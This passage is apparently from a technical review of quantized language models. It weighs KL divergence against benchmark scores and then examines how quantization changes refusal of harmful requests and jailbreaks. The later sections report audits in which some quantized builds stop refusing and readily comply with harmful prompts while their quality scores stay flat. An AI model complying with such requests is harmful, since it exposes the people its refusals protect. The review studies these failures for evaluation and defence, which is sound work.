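Nikolić and colleagues tested KL on the choice people face between published builds of the same model. They collected 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a dense Mistral model that specializes in code. The builds range from about 2 to 10 bits per weight. Each build's overall score is its average over benchmarks of coding, instruction following, tool calling and mathematics, plus general knowledge for Devstral only. The table shows the rank correlation between that score and KL on WikiText-2, with the number of builds in brackets. A correlation of −1 would mean that the build with the lower divergence always scores higher.

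| Builds compared | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| KL above the threshold | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |
| KL at or below the threshold | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Score within 1% of the original's | −0.07 (18) | −0.23 (22) |

The threshold is 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Nikolić and colleagues call the region below it the "silent zone", because ranking builds by KL there no longer ranks them by task score. The strong overall correlations come from heavily compressed builds, such as a 1.88-bit build of Devstral that diverges by 3.5 nats and scores 8.9 out of 100. Within the silent zone, the Qwen build with the lowest divergence, 0.0082 nats, scores 72.4, while the highest score of all 28 builds, 73.1, belongs to the build ranked 16th by KL, with a divergence of 0.0504 nats.

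Nikolić and colleagues chose the threshold so that the correlation below it would not be statistically significant, which partly guarantees this result. Their alternative, in the last row of the table, avoids this by selecting builds on their scores, but that narrows the range of scores, which weakens any correlation. When they also admitted builds that had lost up to 2% (Devstral) or 2.5% (Qwen) of the original's score, the correlation became significant again, at −0.41 for Devstral and −0.55 for Qwen.

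They also tried 14 variants of the measure, one of them on Qwen only. These included the median and high percentiles of KL, the perplexity ratio, top-1 agreement, contexts of 8,192 tokens, and KL on replies alone. No variant had a correlation stronger than 0.25 in either group of near-baseline builds. The variants are far from independent, since a build with a high mean KL usually also has a high median and low top-1 agreement. Even so, the results show that switching from KL to a similar measure, or to more realistic text, would not have solved the problem.

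With only 17 Qwen builds and 16 Devstral builds, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (−0.53 to +0.54 for Qwen and −0.63 to +0.33 for Devstral), so a moderately useful relationship remains possible. The scores are also noisy. The Q6_K builds of Devstral from unsloth and bartowski both take 6.56 bits per weight and diverge by 0.0027 nats, yet one scores 71.1 and the other 69.7. All 16 near-baseline Devstral builds score between 69.0 and 71.1. If two such similar builds can differ by 1.4 points, no measure of divergence could rank the whole group reliably. Repeating the benchmarks several times for each build would show how much of the variation reflects real differences between the builds.

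All four researchers are from ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, including 18 of the 69 builds. ByteShape has an interest in the result because its builds can look worse by KL than rivals of the same size. Its 4.15-bit build of Qwen, which has the highest score, diverges by 0.0504 nats, while a 4.16-bit build from unsloth diverges by 0.0334.

Nikolić and colleagues list the KL and score of every build, so anyone can repeat the calculation excluding ByteShape's models. Leaving out the two ByteShape builds in Qwen's near-baseline group changes the correlation from 0.00 to about −0.28. With 15 builds, this is still far from significant, but it is close to the −0.24 for Devstral, where no ByteShape build falls below the threshold. The two correlations are more consistent with a weak relationship than with none.

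### Choosing a build for each prompt

An average over Wikipedia text might miss differences that matter for a particular task, so Nikolić and colleagues also measured the KL of five near-baseline Qwen builds on each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming tasks. The geometric mean KL was 8% to 22% higher on problems that a build failed than on those it solved. This relationship is real, but much too weak to predict which problems a build will fail.

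They then used KL to choose between two builds, pairing ByteShape's 3.93-bit build with each of five builds from other publishers. Each pairing had 163 to 190 problems that only one of the two builds solved. On those problems, choosing the build with the lower KL for that problem was correct 42.3% to 49.4% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

This second test is weaker evidence against KL than it appears. On WikiText-2, ByteShape's build diverges by 0.069 nats, two to eight times as much as the others, so it probably had the higher KL on most of the programming problems too. If so, the rule chose the other build almost every time, and its success rate mainly reflects that ByteShape's build solved slightly more of the disputed problems. A fairer test would compare a build's KL on each problem with that build's own average, or pair builds with the same mean KL.

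### The number of disagreements and their direction

A simple identity explains how a build can diverge from its original without scoring lower. Suppose the original solves $N_p$ of $N$ problems and the build solves $N_q$. Let $V$ be the number of problems that only one of them solves, and let $f$ be the share of these that the build solves. The build gains $fV$ problems and loses $(1-f)V$, so

$$N_q = N_p + fV - (1-f)V = N_p + V(2f-1)$$

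Dividing by $N$ gives the change in score:

$$\text{score change} = \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

With 1,000 problems and 80 disagreements, $f = 0.5$ means 40 gains and 40 losses, which leaves the score unchanged. If $f$ is 0.4, the build gains 32 problems and loses 48, so its score falls by 1.6 points. At $f = 0.45$, the same 1.6-point drop would take 160 disagreements.

The identity follows from counting, and it holds for any two models on a benchmark where each problem is scored right or wrong. It separates two quantities that KL might predict, the number of disagreements and $f$. Among the near-baseline builds, KL's correlation with the number of disagreements is +0.94 for Qwen and +0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with $f$ is only −0.14 for Qwen and −0.41 for Devstral, and neither is significant.

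KL tracks the number of disagreements between the original and quantized models because larger changes in the probabilities reverse more close decisions. It cannot show whether those reversals correct mistakes or cause them, because the formula does not include which answer is right. For example, if two options with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 swap places, KL is 0.0008 nats in either case.

In heavily compressed builds, KL does correlate with direction, because large errors do more harm than good. The theory of random errors shows how this effect fades. For a choice between two options, dividing the excess of losses over gains by the number of flips gives

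$$1 - 2f \approx 0.6\,\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_0}\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the errors, $\rho_0$ is the density of decisions near a tie, and $\rho_1$ is the rate at which that density rises as the right option pulls ahead. As the errors shrink, the split approaches half and half.

Much of the remaining difference in score is due to chance. If each of 80 disagreements is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the change in score on 1,000 problems has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. A quantized model that is neither better nor worse than the original could easily score a point higher or lower.

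Nikolić and colleagues suggest that direction also depends on the task, because a small deviation can spoil the rest of a mathematical solution, whereas many different programs can meet the same specification. Their results only partly support this. Among the near-baseline builds of Qwen, higher KL was correlated with a worse direction (−0.52) on GSM8K-V, which presents school mathematics problems as images, when the model reasoned at length before answering. On the original, text-based GSM8K, the correlations were practically zero for both models.

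### How far the two studies conflict

Helcig and colleagues varied only the amount of noise and measured KL over the ten most likely tokens. Nikolić and colleagues compared files from several publishers, made with different recipes and calibration texts, and measured KL over the full vocabulary on WikiText-2. Because of these differences, a threshold from one study doesn't carry over exactly to the other.

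Even so, the results are mostly compatible. Fourteen of the 69 published builds have a KL below 0.01 nats, and all of them score no more than about 1% below their original. In both studies, then, a KL below 0.01 was a reliable sign of little or no loss in performance. Many of the published builds above 0.01 score just as well, including a Qwen build at 0.094 nats and a Devstral build at 0.060.

The straight line from the noise experiment can also explain why the correlation vanishes among good builds. The cut-offs that Nikolić and colleagues used imply that the original Qwen model scored about 72.1. Its seven builds with a KL between 0.08 and 0.13 nats average about 1.5 points less. A line from the original's score through that average predicts a difference of only about 0.75 points between the lowest and highest KL in the near-baseline group. The actual scores in that group vary by 2.4 points,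 which could easily hide a small real effect of KL.

Helcig and colleagues similarly call benchmarks "a blunt instrument" for builds close to the original. When they compared SLQ with a rival method on Qwen3-8B, both methods' benchmark scores levelled off near the original model's above about 4 bits per weight, but their expected acceptance rates still differed.

The studies disagree about how much the quantization recipe matters. With random noise, more divergence reliably meant lower accuracy once the noise was large enough. If some recipes protect task performance better than others at the same KL, the relationship between KL and task performance would differ from publisher to publisher, and KL would rank their builds badly even with perfectly precise scores. Adding noise to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and scoring it on the same benchmarks as the published builds would help settle how much the recipe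 matters.

### Long reasoning

Nikolić and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for nearly all their benchmarks, and in that setting Q4_K_M quantization barely changes scores. Two Q4_K_M builds of Qwen diverge from the original by 0.014 and 0.021 nats and score 71.9 and 72.2, against about 72.1 for the original. Two Q4_K_M builds of Devstral both diverge by 0.022 nats and score 69.4 and 69.6, against about 69.7 for the original. Other studies have found larger losses, often on tasks that need much longer inputs or outputs.

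*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The table shows some of the results in percent. AIME25 is a mathematics competition, GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and MBPP is a set of short programming tasks. The last column shows the average change in reasoning length.

| Build | AIME25 | GPQA | MBPP | Tool use over several turns | Reasoning length |
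| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-4B, 16-bit | 76.7 | 70 | 92 | 52.1 | |
| 4-bit, round-to-nearest | 50.0 | 58 | 65 | – | +43% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 80.0 | 63 | 94 | – | +8% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 73.3 | 68 | 90 | 50.9 | +12% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 63.3 | 52 | 88 | 31.4 | +49% |
| Qwen3-30B, 16-bit | 86.7 | 71 | 89 | 55.9 | |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 86.7 | 74 | 90 | 54.1 | +4% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 83.3 | 74 | 84 | 47.3 | +19% |

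AIME25 has only 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points, and the GPQA and MBPP figures come from 100 questions each. Most of the 4-bit differences in the table could therefore be due to chance. The smaller model's losses under round-to-nearest and its drop in tool use at 3 bits are too large to be due to chance.

Other studies of reasoning models broadly agree. For one Qwen-based model, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports average scores over five benchmarks of 63.5% at 16 bits, 62.2% and 65.2% for two 4-bit builds, and 56.0% and 57.3% for two 3-bit builds. On AIME, scores fell from 45.6% to 30.0% with the 3-bit builds. The loss at 4 bits evidently depends on the model, since in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) a 4-bit GPTQ build of the L1 model did significantly worse than the original on AIME, GPQA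 and law-school admission questions, however long it reasoned.

The loss on reasoning tasks also depends on the calibration text. Lian and colleagues calibrated the builds in their main comparison on mathematical reasoning written by the original model. When they calibrated the 3-bit GPTQ build of Qwen3-4B on Wikipedia text instead, its average accuracy was 28% rather than 65%, and its reasoning was two and a half times as long. Many published builds are calibrated on general text, so they may lose more on reasoning tasks than the table suggests. A KL measured on WikiText-2 could easily miss this loss, because the test text is similar to the text used for calibration.

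The usual explanation for losses in long reasoning is that small errors compound. *Right On Q* (2026) trained 2-bit and 3-bit models on their own outputs. In five of six settings, its largest gain over the best rival method was on AIME or LiveCodeBench, where models write thousands of tokens. Helcig and colleagues seem to contradict the usual explanation, concluding that errors do not compound over longer sequences. They found that the 5.70-bit build of Qwen3-8B disagreed with its original about equally often at every point in a reply. But they made the build follow the original's text, for at most 512 tokens, so a wrong step could never lead to another. The test rules out disagreement that grows even when the build follows the original's text, but it does not measure what happens when the build continues from its own mistakes.

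A quantized model can reason for longer than the original without scoring lower. Helcig and colleagues ran three builds of Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, three times each. The 5.70-bit build, with a KL of 0.0023 nats, used exactly as many reasoning tokens as the original on average. A 4.72-bit build used 2.2% more and a uniform 4-bit build 2.9% more, although both scored half a point higher than the original. These increases in length are small but statistically clear. Longer reasoning can also make a quantized model slower overall. In one of Lian and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit build of Qwen3-4B generated each token faster than the 16-bit model but took 292 seconds to finish a benchmark, compared with 285.

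### Long documents and other languages

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Three of the tasks had inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and two required long replies. The 8-bit builds lost less than one point on average. The 4-bit builds lost 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with the bitsandbytes library's nf4 format.

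Llama-3.1-70B in nf4 lost 59 points on ONERULER, a test of finding a fact in a long text in one of 26 languages. This one result accounts for about a third of nf4's average loss if all 25 combinations of model and task count equally. Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6 points on the same task in the same format, so neither the number of bits nor the size of the model explains Llama's loss.

Losses on retrieval tasks increased with input length. At 128,000 tokens, the worst 4-bit method lost up to 23 points on average across models. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in how a model encodes token positions may accumulate over a long text. They did not measure KL. The usual test on WikiText-2 uses chunks of 512 tokens, so it could not have detected such a problem. Even the 8,192-token contexts that Nikolić and colleagues tried are far shorter than 128,000 tokens.

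On ONERULER, the 4-bit builds lost 2.1 to 4.6 points in English. With nf4, the loss was 14 points in other widely used languages and 8.4 points in languages with little text online. The latter loss may be smaller only because the original model had less accuracy to lose in those languages. GPTQ lost slightly more on non-Latin scripts, while nf4 lost more on languages in the Latin alphabet. There is little other evidence to compare with these results. According to *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies of quantized models' accuracy used only English benchmarks.

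Some large losses probably have nothing to do with rounding. *OWL* (2025), a study of how well models recall books in translation, found that an 8-bit build of Llama-3.1-70B lost up to 25 points while a 4-bit build of the same model stayed close to the original. A fault in the 8-bit build or in the software is a more likely cause. KL would be useful here because an 8-bit build normally diverges very little, so a high value would expose the fault.

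### Code and tool use

Code and tool use often hold up well at 4 bits when judged only by the final score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that write Python programs, run them and correct them. None of the 4-bit builds had a statistically significant loss of accuracy. But Devstral-Small-2507 tried to use its tool much less often, in 27.0% of cases with AWQ and 21.4% with GPTQ, compared with 42.0% at 16 bits. Most of its tool calls had the wrong format, which may be why using the tool less hardly affected its accuracy.

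A benchmark's rules can also hide damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* tested software agents on *τ²-bench*, which allows ten failed tool calls per task. The quantized agents made more failed calls than the originals but recovered from each one as reliably, so they usually finished within the limit and their scores stayed the same. A stricter limit could have lowered their scores.

The effect of quantization also depends on the task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that Dong and colleagues found 4-bit quantization lowered results by 1% to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) studied tool use in Polish and found that a 7-billion-weight model did about equally well at every level from 8 bits down to 3, but its performance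 collapsed below that. Giving the model one chance to repair each malformed step raised its success rate at 8 bits from 0.448 to 0.567, a larger change than any caused by quantization between 8 and 3 bits.

Results from small tests of this kind can vary widely with the prompt and scoring method. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit builds on 20 tasks in which a tool temporarily fails. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 8-bit build scored from 50 points lower to 35 points higher than the 4-bit build, depending on the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B under one prompt, the 8-bit build scored 28.3 points higher when the scoring allowed formatting errors but 15.0 points lower when it did not, because the 8-bit build made more formatting errors.

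### The Aider result

In November 2024, Paul Gauthier, the developer of the programming assistant Aider, tested several versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on his code-editing benchmark. Willison (2024) relayed the early results in *Quantization matters*. The 16-bit model scored 71.4%, while a Q4_K_M build running in Ollama, a program for using models locally, scored 53.4%. Willison called this "a massive drop in quality". If a drop this large were typical, Q4_K_M would be unsuitable for programming.

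Gauthier later revised the results. According to aider's *Details matter with open source models* (2024), the first version of the article included the wrong Ollama models, and earlier Ollama runs had used the default context window of about 2,000 tokens. Ollama silently discards the oldest part of any request longer than that. The corrected runs used a window of at least 8,000 tokens, except for one run that shows the effect of the default.

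| Version | Tasks solved | Replies in the correct edit format |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| 16-bit, Ollama | 71.4% | 90.2% |
| 4-bit, MLX | 72.2% | 88.7% |
| Q4_K_M, Ollama | 66.9% | 94.0% |
| Q2_K, Ollama | 61.7% | 91.7% |
| 16-bit, Ollama, 2,000-token window | 51.9% | 46.2% |

The short window lowered the 16-bit model's score by almost 20 points, to 51.9%, a far larger drop than even Q2_K quantization caused. That score is so close to the original 53.4% for Q4_K_M that the window probably explains most of the early drop, although the wrong model files may have contributed.

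A gap of 4.5 points remains between Q4_K_M and the 16-bit model in Ollama. All the percentages fit a benchmark of 133 tasks, which would make the gap six tasks. If 20 results had changed, with 13 losses and 7 gains, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 26% of the time. Online services that all claimed to run the model unquantized in BF16 scored between 68.4% and 72.2%, a range almost as large as the gap in Ollama.

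Measuring KL could have exposed the mistake early. A KL test gives both models the same text, so the result depends on the weights and the arithmetic, not on the context window someone later sets in Ollama. Q4_K_M builds usually diverge by 0.01 to 0.03 nats on WikiText-2, and none of the published builds of Qwen3.6 or Devstral in that range lost close to 18 points. A normal KL for this build would have been a good reason to check the settings before blaming quantization.

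## Refusal and other safety behaviour after quantization

A quantized model can keep its benchmark scores and still respond differently to requests that the original would decline. The usual measure of this is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that a model declines. Developers mostly measure it on the 16-bit model.

### How an average can hide a change in refusal

Mean KL on Wikipedia text is weak evidence about refusal because the text contains no harmful requests. At none of the scored positions does the model have to choose between refusing and complying. Adding harmful requests to the text helps only a little if a single average covers every position. Refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply, according to work by Qi and colleagues that Kaya cites, and the rest of the reply mostly follows from them. Suppose a test text has 10,000 scored positions,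 and five of them settle whether the model refuses. The divergence is 1.0 nat at those five and 0.01 nats everywhere else:

$$\frac{5 \times 1.0 + 9{,}995 \times 0.01}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0105$$

A KL divergence of one nat at the token where a reply begins could mean that the probability of opening with a refusal drops from 95% to 29%. Yet the mean divergence rises only from 0.0100 to 0.0105 nats. Two Q4_K_M builds of the same Qwen model differ by 0.007 nats, 14 times that increase.

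Scoring only the reply removes the unrelated text but still averages over the whole reply. Suppose the original refuses a borderline request 60% of the time and the build 40%, and the choice depends entirely on the first token. If nothing else about that token changes, its divergence is

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.081 \text{ nats}$$

If the original model refuses 60% of the time and the quantized build 40%, the change adds 0.081 nats of KL divergence over the whole reply. That is close to the minimum for any 20-point change, which Pinsker's inequality puts at $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$ nats. Over a 100-token reply, it averages 0.0008 nats per token, less than llama.cpp's measurement of 0.0014 nats for the 8-bit build of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. The divergence would also be 0.081 nats if refusals rose from 40% to 60%, so KL does not show whether a build has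 become more or less willing to help.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, tested eleven models with 1,894 prompts after quantizing the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for the text so far. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Quantizing the weights of Llama 3 8B to Q4_K_M raises its perplexity by about the same amount (2.8%), which people routinely accept. Q4_K_M may not cause the same loss of refusals, because errors in the weights and errors in the cache can have different effects, but a small change in perplexity does not rule out such a loss.

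### An audit of 51 models and formats

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the common shortcut of skipping safety tests when a quantized build's text quality looks fine. The audit covered 51 combinations of model and format: six models with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights in up to seven GGUF formats each, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Each combination ran on about 735 ordinary prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality measures were BERTScore and ROUGE-L, which compare a model's output with a reference text, and a coherence score. The audit did not measure KL divergence, so its results apply to KL only by analogy.

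Kadadekar calls a build a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 points of the baseline, or improves, while its refusal rate falls by at least 10 points. Nine builds meet this definition, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. Mistral-7B in Q2_K narrowly misses it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

| Model | Format | BERTScore change, points | Refusal change, points |
| :--- | :--- | ---: | ---: |
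| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

The refusal figures are all consistent with a set of 220 prompts, which matches the audit's 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past a model's refusals). The smallest fall is therefore 25 prompts and the largest 150. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same measurements, gives 18.3 points as the smallest change it can reliably detect, and four of the nine hidden-danger builds changed by less than that. But a paired comparison is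 more sensitive. Even if a build with a net loss of 27 refusals had lost 54 and gained 27, McNemar's statistic would be $27^2/81 = 9$, for a p-value of about 0.003. Chance is unlikely to explain any of the ten falls.

Most GGUF builds changed very little by comparison. For the next table, an AI model, Gemma 3 12B, classified each reply as a refusal or not. The last column gives the largest change in either direction for any model. A build counts as rejected if it failed Kadadekar's combined safety checks.

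| Format | Builds | Hidden danger | Rejected | Largest change in judged refusal, points |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.36 |

For Q4_K_M, 2.73 points is six prompts out of 220. This is good evidence that the format did not cause refusal to collapse in these six models, but it cannot exclude a loss of several points. If 20 judgements changed in total, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so the true loss could be 6 or 7 points.

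The scoring method has a large effect on these results. The falls in the first table are based on about 15 text patterns that match typical refusal phrases, so a refusal in unusual words counts as compliance. For Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ, refusal fell by 68 points when scored with the patterns and by 44 when scored with Gemma. For Phi-2 in GPTQ, the refusal rate was 3.2% with the patterns and 41.9% with Gemma. The two methods differed even more for Mistral-7B in Q4_K_M, by 65 points, so the losses of 11 to 16 points for Mistral in the first table could largely be changes in wording.

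Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the replies as a check and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them. Agreement was 98.0% on bias questions but 73.8% on truthfulness. Kadadekar reports that all ten classifications stayed the same under the second set of labels. No human annotators took part, and the two AI judges may make the same mistakes.

Kadadekar also correlated every quality score with every safety score, separately for each model. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. If quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would agree on the sign in only about one pairing in 32, so one would expect roughly 35 of the 36 to be mixed. The result is consistent with quality scores carrying no information about safety, but it doesn't establish that the relationship reverses from one model family to another.

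### Did the software cause the AWQ and GPTQ losses?

The AWQ and GPTQ builds differed from the GGUF builds in software as well as rounding. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. Ollama normally puts each prompt into the model's chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. With AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, the test script has to apply the template, and the audit does not state which one it used. Without a template, a chat model may treat a harmful request as text to continue, and its safety training could have much less effect because it took place in the chat format.

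This would explain several of the audit's results. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds lost refusals, while most Q3_K_S builds hardly changed, even though they use fewer bits per weight. Text quality also improved more than rounding could plausibly explain. For Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ, BERTScore rose by 8.5 points and ROUGE-L by 27.3. Banterhearts attributes these gains to the model writing long, coherent answers to harmful requests instead of short refusals. But the quality scores come from ordinary tasks such as summarizing and writing code, so compliance with harmful requests cannot have raised them, whereas a different template, length limit or stopping rule could have. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026) also lists separate runs as the source of the quality data for different formats, so these settings may have differed.

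Other tests of AWQ, described below, have found much smaller effects, though mostly on different models. However, some of the damage in the audit looks like genuine quantization error. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost quality and refused less often, as expected if rounding had harmed this small model in general.

Running the unquantized originals in the same software, with the same prompts, would separate the two explanations. If their refusal rates also fell, rounding could not be the cause. Kadadekar had already loaded 16-bit originals outside Ollama for another experiment, so this control would have taken little extra work. Without it, the audit supports testing each build's refusals in the software that will run it, but does not establish that AWQ and GPTQ destroy safety training that Q4_K_M preserves.

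### Refusal wording and internal signals

Kadadekar noticed that builds with large losses also phrase their remaining refusals differently. An intact model tends to use a few stock openings, while the damaged builds used many, and their refusals were longer. The audit turns this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index, from four features of a build's refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening;
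- the share whose opening is unique;
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of their variety;
- the average length.

The score is a weighted sum of the changes in each feature from the original model, with the size of each change rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all builds. Features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals get more weight. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the share of unique openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. These changes give a score of 0.43, which the audit classes as high risk.

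With a cut-off of 0.10, the index marks 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low risk and flags the other 22, including all ten from the first table. The share of unique openings alone identifies nine of those ten. Kadadekar designed the index using these same builds. Leaving out one build at a time and recalculating the weights gave the same outcome, but the choice of features and the cut-off came from the full set. The index also flags every AWQ and GPTQ build, so it may partly detect a difference in software. Computing it requires collecting the model's replies to harmful prompts, which is most of the work of a direct safety test.

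Four measurements of the models' internal states, on 17 of the 51 combinations, did no better. The refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations associated with refusing, had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's in every quantized build, including those whose refusals had collapsed. Changes in how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy were also uninformative. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, but this was equally true in builds that still refused normally.

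The fourth measurement, the change in the entropy of a reply's first token, is the closest to KL, but it did not separate dangerous builds from the rest either ($p = 0.606$). Entropy depends only on how spread out the probabilities are. If the original refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and a build swaps the two, the entropy is unchanged but the KL divergence is 1.76 nats. KL at the same position might therefore separate the dangerous builds even though entropy did not.

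### Why other audits reach different conclusions

Researchers questioned indirect measures of safety before this audit. According to Kadadekar, Xu and colleagues, who worked with Llama 2 and related models, argued in 2024 that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of compressed models, and Hong and colleagues found in the same year that behaviour related to trust can change while general usefulness holds up. Early results differed on whether quantization improves or harms safety, since Belkhiter and colleagues found that quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than their originals.

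*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compares several quantization methods on the same models. According to Kaya, it audits 66 quantized variants and finds that no method is consistently the safest. One version of the paper gives detailed figures for two models on OpenSafetyMini, a set of 1,067 safety questions. The table shows the percentage of replies that an AI judge considered safe.

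| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |

QUIK is the safest of the 4-bit methods for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. AWQ lowers the safety score by only 3.6 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral. Llama is safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4 bits, so a build's size alone is a poor predictor of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues conclude that vector quantization, which rounds groups of weights together, is best at 2 bits. However, both of the 2-bit methods they compared use vector quantization, so the comparison cannot show that it is better than other types.

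Five linguists also rated the replies of some Llama versions, and the AI judge agreed with human ratings 92% of the time. By the linguists' labels, the share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8% for the 2-bit QuIP# build. Only about half of that fall came from unsafe replies, and most of the rest came from garbled or repetitive text, a distinction that a single safety percentage doesn't show.

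Multiple-choice safety tests can completely miss a loss of refusal, because a model can choose the safe answers and still comply with harmful requests. Kharinaev and colleagues tested an "abliterated" copy of Llama-3.1-8B, from which someone had deliberately removed the tendency to refuse. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, the same as the normal model, but only 63.3% of its replies to open questions were safe.

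Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), each at six sampling temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. A panel of six AI models judged about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, 4-bit quantization left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

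Temperature affected the consistency of the models' decisions more than quantization did. At a temperature of 1, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success changed little. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Repeated sampling can still make a small drop in the refusal rate noticeable. A model that refuses a request 99% of the time has an 18% chance of giving at least one harmful reply in 20 independent attempts, and a model that refuses 97% of the time has a 46% chance.

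Most of these audits use English prompts, and results in other languages can be quite different. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports results on the Korean version of MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts. Gemma-7B gave safe replies to 50.9% of them at full precision, 45.3% with AWQ and 43.9% with GPTQ. For Llama-3.1-8B, AWQ lowered the share of safe replies from 15.2% to 9.6% and the share of unsafe replies from 26.3% to 22.4%, while invalid replies rose from 58.1% to 67.6%. With SmoothQuant, 99.7% of Gemma-7B's replies were invalid and none were unsafe, so this broken model would rank as the safest if only unsafe replies were counted.

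The audits differ in models, methods, prompts and scoring, which could explain much of the disagreement. Each build also has its own rounding errors, which may contribute. Kaya's experiments with artificial errors of the same size suggest that the particular pattern of errors matters. If so, even two 4-bit builds of one model can differ.

### Truthfulness, bias and over-refusal

There is less evidence about truthfulness than about refusal. According to Kharinaev and colleagues, Jin and colleagues found in 2024 that truthfulness dropped significantly in 2-bit GPTQ models, while social biases mostly stayed the same. Kadadekar also measured truthfulness, but with only 50 questions per build, so each answer changes the score by 2 points. The two AI judges disagreed on about a quarter of these answers.

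Hua and colleagues found that an overall bias score can hide changes in individual answers. Measured bias also depends on the form of the question. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that a quantized model can pass the standard refusal and multiple-choice checks and still volunteer stereotypes in answers to open questions. In tests covering eight languages, it did so in 24% to 27% of answers, depending on the level of compression.

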